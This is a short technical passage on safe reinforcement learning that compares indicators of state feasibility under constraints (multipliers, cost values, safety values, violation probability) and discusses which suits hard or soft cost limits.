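| Indicator | What it estimates | Threshold | Dependence on the policy | Random environments | What a proof would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier λ(s) | violations added up over training | varies by task | all policies during training | uses expected cost | the best policy for each multiplier and a known range of returns |
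| Cost value V_c(s) | expected cost of the current policy | d | current policy | uses expected cost | an upper bound of at most d proves feasibility |
| Lowest cost value C(s) | expected cost of the safest policy | d | only through the data | uses expected cost | a lower bound above d proves infeasibility |
| Best safety value V_h*(s) | worst moment under the safest policy | zero | only through the data | the sign can mislead | checks of every state and action |
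| Violation probability φ(s) | chance of any violation | an acceptable probability | policy being evaluated | gives the probability directly | a bound on the estimation error |

The entries for C(s) and V_h*(s) assume the learner can find the minimum over all actions. Taking this minimum can also make infeasible states appear feasible, as can a policy that exploits errors in its cost network.

No published experiment appears to have scored multiplier labels and safety-value labels on the same states. On the available evidence, the best achievable safety value is the better indicator for a hard constraint in a nearly deterministic environment. It has a natural threshold, depends less on training history, and can be verified in small systems. For a positive cost limit, C(s) is the natural choice, because a state can satisfy the limit even if its safety value is positive. A multiplier is more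 useful for finding feasible states where safety reduces the reward, which no other quantity in the table measures.
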